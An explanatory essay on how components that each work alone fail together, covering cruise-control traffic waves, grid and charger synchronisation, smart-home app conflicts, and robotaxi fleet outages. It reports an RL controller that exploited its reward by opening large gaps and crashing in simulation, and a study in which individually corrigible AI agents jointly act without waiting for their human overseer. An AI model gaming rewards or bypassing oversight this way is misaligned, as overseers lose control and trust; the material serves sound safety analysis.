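The gain also depends on how quickly the speed varies, since a car may smooth out a brief jolt and still enlarge a slow swing. For a guarantee, the gain must be at most 1 at every frequency. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, modelled a car with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an empty road and a set gap behind another car. Leaving out sensor delay, the model is

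acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(u − v),

where s is the gap to the car ahead, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. T is the desired gap in seconds, and η is the distance to keep at a standstill. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. From this equation one can work out that the gain never exceeds 1 if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

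A longer gap and a stronger reaction to the speed difference therefore both help. For example, with T at 1.5 seconds and k₁ at 0.05, k₂ must be at least 0.63. Sensor delay makes the requirement stricter.

A car can fail this condition and still follow a steady leader well. Gunter and colleagues call a system plant stable if it returns to its steady state once disturbances stop. String stability instead describes how a disturbance changes as it passes down the line of cars.

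### Commercial cruise control on the road

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. In each test, a lead car drove through a planned series of speeds and the test car followed under adaptive cruise control. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted their mathematical model, which included a sensor delay, to each car at its shortest and longest following distances. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

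With the fitted values and no delay, the left side of the condition above is between 0.30 and 0.89, but it must be at least 2. Faster sensors alone would therefore not have made these cars string stable.

The researchers checked the result for one model, a full-size sedan, with real cars. Seven identical sedans, set to their shortest following distance, drove behind a lead car at 50 mph. The lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one before it, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and handed control to the driver. The disturbance had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average factor of about 1.23 per car. At that rate, ten cars would enlarge a disturbance nearly eightfold.

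The fitted model had predicted a swing of only 21 mph, so it underestimated the problem for this sedan. Nobody tested the other six car models in a line of real cars, but they differed a great deal in simulation. A simulated line failed if a car dropped below its system's minimum speed or touched the car in front. Lines of one mid-size SUV at its shortest following distance failed once they had more than four vehicles, while lines of a hybrid hatchback could have up to 15 without failing. The simulation left out emergency braking, so real cars might not have crashed where simulated ones did.

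A string-unstable system can still reduce some disturbances, as the earlier study *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found for a 2015 luxury electric car in lines of moderate length. Human drivers create traffic waves too, and according to the paper on the seven 2018 cars, commercial cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than people do, though the study did not compare the two. Manufacturers may have changed their software since 2018, so the findings may not apply to cars on sale today.

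### A hundred cars in Tennessee

Well-tuned cars might absorb the traffic waves that badly tuned ones enlarge. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an early test with 22 cars on a circular track. People drove 21 of the cars normally, while the researchers controlled the speed of the remaining car to damp the waves that formed. That one car could calm the waves the others produced, but the track had no lane changes, exits or new arrivals.

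From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of American universities and industry partners tested the idea with 100 specially equipped cars in ordinary traffic on the Interstate 24 motorway near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-layer system they used. A central server, the Speed Planner, estimated the state of the traffic and sent target speeds over the mobile network. A controller in each car combined its target with its own local measurements. The cars did not communicate with one another.

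The cars reported their own speeds to the server every second, but data on the wider traffic came from a commercial service about three minutes late. That data was averaged over all lanes and over road segments of roughly half a mile. Traffic waves typically move backwards at 15 to 20 km/h, so in three minutes a wave travels 750 metres to a kilometre. The Speed Planner therefore had to estimate each wave's current position from the delayed data.

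On 97 of the 100 cars, the onboard controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It changed the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control, as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel. The manufacturer's system still operated the brakes and accelerator and was responsible for keeping a safe distance. Ordinary code limited each requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always to between 20 and 73 mph.

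Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe how the controller evolved. The first version received penalties for its own car's fuel use and for sharp acceleration. In simulation it opened up large gaps and even crashed, which spared it further penalties. In the second version, some controllers saved fuel for their own car but not for the traffic as a whole. For the third, the engineers counted the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind as well, and also lengthened the period over which they judged the result. The simulated crashes stopped, and fuel economy for the whole group rose by 20%. The reward for the final version was

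r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − (c₃/n) Σ Eᵢ − c₄P.

Here, a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v* the target speed from the server. Eᵢ is the fuel use of car i in a group of n, P is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise, and the c's are weights. The Eᵢ term rewards the controller for saving fuel in the traffic behind it, even though it can't observe that traffic.

In a simulation based on recorded I-24 traffic, with 4% automated cars, the final controller improved fuel economy by 9.1%. But the simulated cars all drove in one lane, so other cars could not cut into the gaps that the automated cars opened. A network trained for low speeds raised miles per gallon by about 23% in stop-and-go waves, but cut traffic speed by 27.5% on a free-flowing road. The engineers therefore used a second network above 60 mph.

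The effect on real roads is much less certain. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page claims the experiment showed that automated cars can smooth waves and reduce fuel use for everyone when they make up about 5% of traffic, but it gives neither the size of the effect nor a margin of error. The 9.1% comes from simulation, not from measurements of the 100 cars.

The evidence is better for one of the three cars without the learned controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) analyses that car's drive along 9.33 kilometres of I-24 between 8 and 9 am on 16 November. The car reduced variations in speed over time and between vehicles. But this was one car on one morning, and traffic waves also fade on their own.

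Researchers can at least see what the surrounding traffic did, because 276 cameras on 40 poles track the vehicles along 4.2 miles of the road. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* reports 143,010 miles and 3,780 hours of recorded driving for 16 November alone. Researchers still need to compare that day with similar days without the test cars, because weather, crashes and demand change the waves from one day to the next. Data for such comparisons now exist. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday rush hours from the same cameras to reconstruct more than 500,000 vehicle paths, but it estimates the potential savings from smoothing rather than the 100 cars' actual savings.

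### The 50.2 Hz problem

Devices on a power grid can react all at once, rather than one after another like cars in a line, because the grid's frequency is nearly the same at every socket. In Europe it should be 50 Hz. It rises when power stations and solar panels supply more than people use, and falls when they supply less.

Germany's older connection rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. The inverter, which converts a panel's output for the grid, did this automatically. The rule was harmless while there were few panels. But by the end of 2011, Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar capacity, much of it under the old rule, while the continental grid held reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. On a sunny day, a small surplus of power could have made the inverters disconnect several times that amount within a fraction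 of a second, causing a dangerous shortage.

The grid could realistically reach such a frequency. In November 2006, the European grid split into three parts after operators switched off a power line in northern Germany, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 Hz.

Newer German rules require inverters to reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, by 40% per hertz, and to disconnect only at 51.5 Hz. If inverters are supplying 10 gigawatts and the frequency reaches 50.3 Hz, the grid loses all 10 gigawatts under the old rule and 0.4 gigawatts under the new one. A 2012 ordinance also required operators to retrofit about 315,000 existing installations to correct the badly chosen 50.2 Hz cutoff.

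The first step was a common-cause failure. Each inverter would have disconnected even if it had been the only one in the country, and none had to learn anything to do so. Devices would have begun to affect one another afterwards, as the lost power pulled the frequency down and triggered other protective devices. If the inverters had then all reconnected as soon as the frequency returned to normal, they could have brought back the surplus and started the cycle again.

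### One price, many chargers

A price can make devices act at the same time, just as a frequency can. Suppose that 100 electric cars arrive home evenly between 5 and 11 pm, and each charges for three hours at 7 kilowatts. If they start on arrival, at most about 50 charge at once, for a peak of 350 kilowatts. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight and every charger waits for it, all 100 start together and the peak is 700 kilowatts. The cheap rate moves demand out of the evening, as intended, but doubles the peak load on the local cable.

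Switching heaters off also raises demand later, because they have to make up for the lost heating. If 1,000 heaters of 2 kilowatts each normally run a third of the time, with their cycles out of step, they draw about 670 kilowatts together. If a high price switches them all off for an hour, many homes cool below their set temperature. When the price drops, up to 1,000 heaters start at once and draw up to 2,000 kilowatts. They then drift out of step again, because some homes warm up faster than others.

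All these devices follow fixed rules, so an engineer who knows the threshold, the tariff and the number of devices can calculate the new peak in advance and change the rule if the peak is too high. A charger that learns is harder to check. If its software predicts the cheapest hour from past prices, thousands of copies may move together from one hour to another, as the customers of the El Farol bar would with a shared forecast. No line of the program specifies the hour, and the pattern may appear only when many copies run together.

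There is still little evidence of this kind of learned herding on real grids. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding by AI trading agents among the dangers of a smart grid, but it bases this on a constructed scenario rather than grid measurements. The 50.2 Hz problem and the midnight peak arise without any learning, so an operator has good reason to look for shared thresholds and start times first.

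### Britain's random delay

To keep chargers from all reacting at once, Great Britain requires a random delay in new private charge points sold for homes and workplaces. The rule is in the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, most of which took effect on 30 June 2022. A charge point must wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate, and an operator must be able to raise that maximum remotely to 1,800 seconds. The owner can override the delay, and fast services that help to balance the grid are exempt.

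The same regulations could make chargers start together. By default, new charge points must avoid the weekday peaks from 8 to 11 am and from 4 to 10 pm, although owners can change these hours. Without a delay, cars plugged in during the evening could all start charging at exactly 10 pm. The government wanted to prevent sudden, synchronised changes in demand that could destabilise the grid.

If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts start at once, demand jumps by 700 megawatts. If their starts are spread evenly over 600 seconds, demand rises by about 70 megawatts a minute, and over 1,800 seconds by about 23. Power stations and batteries can follow a ramp like this much more easily than a jump. With the 600-second spread, the average driver waits five minutes, which hardly matters in a charging session of several hours.

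The delay barely lowers the peak. If all eight chargers on the street receive the same signal, the last one starts after just under nine minutes on average. All eight then draw power together for hours, which still overloads a cable that can't supply them all. To protect the cable, someone has to limit their total power or assign different charging times.

A random delay works best when devices respond to a single event, such as the start of a cheap rate. If the price changes again while some chargers are still waiting, they should check the new price before they start. Otherwise they act on old information, like the chargers with the late meter. If they do check, only some of the chargers respond to each price, much like the robots that switched lifts with a fixed probability. A wait of up to ten minutes would be useless for grid frequency, which explains the exception for fast balancing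 services and Germany's choice of a slope.

No published comparison of British demand before and after the rule seems to isolate the effect of the delay. The case for the delay therefore rests on calculation and on the assumption that chargers in use wait for different lengths of time. An inspector can test that assumption by giving a few hundred chargers the same start signal and recording when each begins to draw power. Testing one charger would show that it waits, but not whether the others wait for the same number of seconds.

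## Conflicts between components that each work as specified

The British chargers all do the same job, so an inspector who tests enough of them together can find a shared start time. Devices with different jobs are harder to test, because each has its own maker, specification and test. Suppose a house has three automatic functions. The fire function sounds an alarm when it detects smoke, and unlocks the front door if someone is at home. The security function locks the door when nobody is at home. Both rely on the same motion sensor. The energy function switches off sockets that draw very little power at night, and the motion sensor is plugged into one of them.

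| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:00 | The family goes to bed and leaves the door unlocked |
| 23:30 | The energy function switches off the sensor's socket |
| 00:00 | After half an hour without a signal, the home's control software marks the house as empty, and the security function locks the door |
| 02:10 | The fire function detects smoke and sounds the alarm, but leaves the door locked because the house is marked as empty |

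Each function met its specification and would pass its own test, in which the sensor has power. Unlocking the door whenever there is smoke would not solve the problem, because the security function would detect an unlocked door in an apparently empty house and lock it again. The underlying mistake is to treat a missing signal as evidence that nobody is there, and none of the three specifications covers a missing signal. A lock that opens by hand from the inside would still let the family out.

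Telephone engineers encountered this problem decades ago and named it feature interaction. Call waiting alerts someone who is already on a call that a second call is coming in, while call forwarding on busy sends that second call elsewhere. Each works well alone, but if a customer has both, the phone system needs a rule for which one handles the second call.

### Searching for conflicts in smart homes

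Around 2018, several research groups wrote programs to search for such conflicts. The groups mostly studied small apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform, where independent developers could write rules such as "turn on the light when the door opens".

In *IotSan*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2018) used model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and looks for a sequence of events that leads to a forbidden state. They translated 150 apps into a form the checker could read and wrote 45 rules, such as "the front door must not be unlocked when no one is at home". They then checked 76 configurations, meaning choices of which apps control which devices. They chose six themselves, and seven student volunteers supplied the other 70.

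The search found 147 violations. Nguyen and colleagues attribute 12 to failed devices or lost messages and 135 to interactions between apps. In 86 of the 135, the house ended in an unsafe physical state. Another 27 involved contradictory commands to one device, and the remaining 22 involved only repeated commands.

One violation required four apps. Two controlled the lights, and a third changed the house's mode when the lights went off at night. The fourth, Unlock Door, responded to the mode change by unlocking the main door while people slept. According to its description, Unlock Door should act only on a user's request, so it did not work as described, and the other three apps exposed the error.

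The figure of 135 also includes problems that have little to do with interaction. One app broke a rule on its own by turning off a heater on cold nights. Another could control either a heater or an air conditioner, but five of the seven volunteers connected both because they thought the app needed them. Twenty-one of the volunteers' configurations broke the rule against running the two together.

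In *Soteria*, Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018) checked SmartThings apps both individually and in groups. Of the 65 apps they checked individually against 35 rules, nine broke a rule, all of them from a community forum. None of the 35 official apps, which Samsung had reviewed before publication, broke a rule on its own. But three of the 28 groups broke rules, and all three included official apps.

In the worst group, one official app changed the home's mode when someone turned off a switch. Another official app cut power to devices that could include the smoke detector and the security system when the mode changed. A resident who installed both and gave them access to the same devices could disable the smoke detector by turning off a light.

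A later tool, HomeGuard, found 663 cases of interference between rules in 146 SmartThings apps, according to *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (2022).

| Tool | Apps | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IotSan | 150 | Model checking of 76 configurations | 135 violations with working devices, 12 more with failures |
| Soteria | 65 | Model checking of single apps and 28 groups | 9 apps and 3 groups that broke rules |
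| HomeGuard | 146 | Extraction of each app's rules, then a logic solver to find clashes | 663 cases of interference |

These counts don't measure how often conflicts occur in real homes, because the researchers chose the combinations. Still, 146 apps form 10,585 pairs, so if each HomeGuard case involved two apps, at most about 6% of pairs were affected. At 6%, a home with ten apps, which form 45 pairs, would have two or three conflicts, though many might be harmless.

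Somebody also has to decide what counts as a conflict. Celik and colleagues flagged an app that sounds an alarm when a flood sensor detects no water. A user explained that he wanted the alarm because it told him when his Christmas tree needed watering.

Searching larger systems quickly becomes impractical. With five related apps and ten devices, IotSan needed under seven seconds to check sequences of six events and more than 23 hours for eleven. All three tools also needed to read an app's rules. A learned controller has no such rules, so an engineer would have to restrict its outputs or test it by experiment.

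### Several programs tuning one mobile network

The same problem occurs in mobile networks, where the controls are faster and more closely connected. In an open radio access network, an operator can buy control programs from different suppliers and run them on a shared controller. One program might save energy while others balance the load between cells or improve coverage. They all adjust the same base stations, often within a second. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts.

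In a direct conflict, two programs request different values for the same setting. If the energy program requests a transmit power of 20 watts for a cell and the coverage program requests 40, the controller can detect the conflict before it changes anything and then apply a priority rule.

In an indirect conflict, the programs change different settings that affect the same result. Suppose a phone at the edge of cell A receives A at −90 decibel-milliwatts (dBm) and the neighbouring cell B at −93. Cell A is crowded, so the load program adds a bonus of 4 decibels to B when phones compare the two cells. B now counts as −89, and the phone switches to it. The coverage program detects the weak signal and tilts A's antenna, which raises A to −85 at that spot. The phone switches back to A, which is crowded again. If the load program then raises the bonus to 9 decibels, the phone returns to B, although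 it receives B at less than a sixth of A's power.

Neither program touched the other's setting, so a check for contradictory commands would find nothing. To detect the conflict, the controller needs either a record that antenna tilt and the bonus both move the boundary between cells, or a way to identify phones switching back and forth between them.

In an implicit conflict, programs interfere with each other through a link that the engineers didn't know about in advance. For example, one program might raise speeds for video users while another reduces how often phones switch cells. Each may make the other's target harder to reach through a chain of effects that nobody has described. An operator may find the conflict only by comparing long records of the network with each program on and off, and day-to-day changes in demand make that comparison harder.

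The same distinctions apply to the house. Opposite commands to the front door are a direct conflict. A heater and an air conditioner working against each other are an indirect conflict, because they are separate devices that change the same temperature. The energy function's effect on the fire function is implicit until someone checks what is plugged into that socket.

### Which way to move for an ambulance

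Components with the same goal can also fail together when they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models that controlled cars on a simulated two-lane road while an emergency vehicle approached from behind. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require cars to move right in this situation, and another on Indian rules, under which cars move left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described each scene in words, and the driving models chose from simple actions such as changing lane or keeping their speed.

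The cars blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations. When both cars used the original GPT-3.5 without the special training, they blocked it in 2 of 40. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

The extra training may instead have made both models drive worse in general, although the cars' choices of side did often conflict. Hammond and colleagues report no runs with two American-trained or two Indian-trained cars, which would have helped test this explanation. Hammond and colleagues also note that the experiment was simple and lacked the complex sensors and continuous control of real driving.

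Carmakers would load the local traffic rules, so the experiment is more relevant to unwritten conventions, such as a habit of passing on the left that one manufacturer's robots might acquire in joint training.

### What a test of each part establishes

A property that is true of every part is not necessarily true of the whole. For example, each charger on a street can draw less than the cable's limit while their combined draw exceeds it.

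A test of a component usually shows that it provides a guarantee if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Once engineers connect the components, each becomes part of the others' surroundings, so all the guarantees hold only if all the assumptions do. The fire function's guarantee assumed a working sensor, but the energy function was specified to save electricity, with no requirement concerning sensors.

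*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to language models and argues that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. The paper is conceptual and leaves experiments for later. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) gives monitoring as an example, since people may be able to monitor each agent but not the group.

Tests of individual components don't show whether their combination is safe, though this doesn't imply that combinations are usually unsafe. For any particular property, someone has to work out whether it carries over from the components to the combination. Researchers have recently done this for an agent's willingness to accept correction.

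### Agents that defer alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) showed that an agent may have its own reason to allow this if it is uncertain what people want. Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to bring a gain of 3 or a loss of 1. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. Waiting for a person who knows the true value and always decides correctly is worth 1.5 on average, because the agent gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise.

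People make mistakes, however, which makes waiting less attractive. In the standard model, a person approves an action of value u with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, consider an agent whose belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that the agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

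|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent that is too confident an action is good takes it without asking, and one that is too confident the action is bad switches itself off.

Agrawal and colleagues then study two agents with the same human overseer. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. It can launch it without permission, wait for the marketing manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

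The table gives the value that agent 1 expects, followed by the value that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. Once both act, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in which neither agent chooses at random. Each agent would defer to the manager if it were the only agent, but together they both bypass her. Waiting would let her run only the other agent's campaign, an outcome the waiting agent expects to lose money.

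The conflict disappears if the effects of the two actions add up. One agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of the other agent's options, so it can't change which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when effects are additive, any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group.

Even a small departure from addition can undo this. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, the limit is again 0.5, and there is a bonus of 0.15 if both agents act. When the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55 on average, so the first agent no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining the values and call such failures the norm, but they leave the plots for a longer version of the paper.

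The model rests on some strong assumptions. The agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Each knows what the other believes but doesn't learn from it. A real agent that discovered another was optimistic about its own campaign might take that optimism as evidence that the campaign was good.

The quality of the human's decisions matters even more. If the manager knew the true values and never made mistakes, waiting could never be worse than acting, because she would have more options and would choose the best one. But with β at 1, she would stop a campaign worth 0.48 about 38% of the time. The paper's conditions imply that the agents would no longer both act if she stopped it less than about 32% of the time, although one might still act alone.

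In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined a different failure, between two countries' AI systems responding to a cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does better by waiting if the other is certain to wait, so a reliable promise would solve the problem. A promise wouldn't help the advertising agents, because agent 1 does better by acting even when agent 2 is certain to wait.

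Other work suggests that corrigibility depends heavily on the details of the setup. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that, in a related model with one agent, small changes such as repeating the game or attaching a penalty to human feedback can break the result. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, work out what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and the human to keep deferring.

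These results are all about models, and nobody has shown that devices on a street behave this way. A charger with fixed rules doesn't calculate what another charger will do, so the argument applies more directly to language-model agents that consider one another's plans and can act before a person replies.

### Properties that carry over

Engineers can often choose a design in which the whole system is safe if each part is. One such design makes the parts' effects additive, and another gives each part a fixed share of a resource. If eight chargers share a cable that can supply 28 kilowatts, and a simple circuit limits each to 3.5 kilowatts, they can't overload the cable whatever their software does. This wastes capacity, since a car charging alone still gets only 3.5 kilowatts.

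A more flexible method starts with a rule about the system's shared state. If the rule holds at the start, and no action by any component can break it, it holds after any sequence of actions. Engineers can then check each component separately. For the house, the rule might be that the front door stays unlocked while the smoke alarm sounds. The fire function passes if it unlocks the door before sounding the alarm. The security function passes only if it never locks the door during an alarm, and the energy function passes if it can't affect the lock or the alarm. The motion sensor no longer matters, because the rule applies whether or not anyone seems to be at home.

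This method works only if components act one at a time. Otherwise they can each make a change that would be safe alone but is unsafe together, as the chargers did when they all read the same meter at the same moment. One solution is to have a single program control each shared device and take requests from the others. For the front door, that program would give fire priority over security. On a mobile network, this arrangement would prevent direct conflicts but not indirect ones, because antenna tilt and the bonus for a neighbouring cell would still move the same boundary.

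Devices can also affect one another without sending messages. Celik and colleagues describe a fire app that opens a water valve to supply the sprinklers and a leak app that closes the valve when it detects water on the floor. In a fire, the sprinklers wet the floor and the leak app shuts them off. Limiting the messages between the two apps would not prevent this, because they interact through the water. The leak app needs to check for smoke as well as water before it closes the valve.

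## When a whole fleet fails together

The fire app and the leak app clash because they do different jobs. The cars in a robotaxi fleet all do the same job with the same software, so they seldom work against each other in this way, but whatever stops one car may stop them all. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which splits a device's failure rate λ into two parts:

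λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

Here (1 − β)λ is the rate of failures that affect one device alone, and βλ is the rate of failures that affect every device at once.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in the road on any evening, and β is the share of those stops that happen to the whole fleet at once. If β is 0, an average of one car stops per evening, and ten or more stop on about one evening in ten million. If β is 0.1, all 1,000 stop together about once in 10,000 evenings, or every 27 years. Each car stops equally often in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from a single car's record which case applies.

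| What the cars share | What can go wrong | Would a test of one car reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | A situation the code handles badly | Yes, if the test includes the situation |
| A map or an update | A faulty file | Yes, if the test uses that file |
| A network or cloud service | A lost connection | Yes, if the tester cuts the connection |
| A pool of human helpers | More questions than they can answer | No, because one car can't fill the queue |

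Robotaxi fleets had two large stoppages between December 2025 and March 2026. In San Francisco, the remote staff who assist the cars were the bottleneck, and in Wuhan the cloud service apparently failed.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

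Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote human helper that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says these requests rose well above the usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers took longer than normal, and some cars stood still at dark junctions, which added to the congestion.

The filing gives Waymo's account of the afternoon. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive.

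| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins to recall cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests surge |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
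| 17:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

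City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent over two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had struggled to get help through the same hotline during an emergency in June 2025.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes it missed many incidents because staff put emergency work before record-keeping. It also says the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut itself.

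### Where the figures come from

Later reports often say that Waymo's cars made about 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, and that people had to move about 60 cars by hand. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising a Fast Company investigation, attributes both figures to public hearings. San Francisco's supervisors did discuss the figures at a hearing on 2 March 2026, but they come from Waymo's filing of 30 January. Earlier in January, Waymo had claimed that the number of stops was confidential. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a judge reprimanded the company for withholding it.

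The filing reports 1,593 stops between noon and 11 pm among 829 cars that spent some time in the outage area. The regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in at most 63 cases, including some where it was parked out of the way of traffic, but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says at least 63 in its summary of the March hearing. SFCTA's statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled must refer to stops, since there were only 829 cars.

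Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Some cars may have been waiting behind another stopped vehicle. But even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, cars would have made more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings without a stop.

### A queue for human helpers

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars, so the following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how such a queue behaves.

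Suppose 20 helpers each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On a normal day, 800 cars each ask once every two hours. That makes 400 requests an hour, and a car gets its answer almost at once. During a blackout, each car asks three times an hour. The fleet then sends 2,400 requests an hour, twice what the helpers can handle, so the backlog grows by 1,200 an hour.

The growth slows down after a while, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach another junction and ask again. If B cars are waiting, the others send 3(800 − B) requests an hour, so the backlog changes by

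3(800 − B) − 1,200

cars per hour. This is zero when B is 400. Half the fleet then stands still at any time, and each car waits 20 minutes for an answer, drives for 20 minutes and has to ask again. The backlog reaches about 310 cars within half an hour.

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Cars waiting | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 7 | About 1 minute |
| 2 | 200 | 10 minutes |
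| 3 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 600 | 30 minutes |

The helpers keep up until each car requests help 1.5 times an hour, three times the normal rate. Beyond that point, the queue grows quickly. An operator who monitors only waiting times would therefore get little warning, although a count of incoming requests would show the rise earlier.

Congestion can make the queue worse. If helpers need two minutes instead of one to assess a crowded junction, they can answer only 600 requests an hour. With three requests per car, 600 cars would then be waiting for an hour each.

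The order in which helpers answer requests may also matter. Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in his comment *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose three cars stand in a line and the rear car asked for help first. If helpers take requests in order of arrival, they clear the rear car while the two cars ahead still block it. By the time it can move, the scene may have changed and it may need a new answer. Smith speculated that poor methods of sorting requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone.

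Suspending the service doesn't empty the queue at once either. Cars already on the road still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a parking place, so they keep adding requests to it. That may be one reason reports to the city peaked after 17:55, though people may also have reported blockages late.

Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. In the example, reducing the rate from three requests an hour to one would remove the queue without adding helpers. A Waymo manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) said that cars in such a region would not need to contact the helpers about dark traffic lights at all. But the whole fleet shares the mark, so if an operator marked the wrong region, every car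 there would cross dark traffic lights with fewer checks.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when it had few cars, and admits that it had to adapt them to its present scale. Similarly, the German rule for solar panels was harmless until many panels were installed.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of them stopped on main roads and elevated highways. Zhang (2026) reports in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that police began receiving calls at about 8:57 pm. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A later Chinese commentary gives the number as 80 to 100.

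Police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a journey that usually takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated ring road and pulled off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic.

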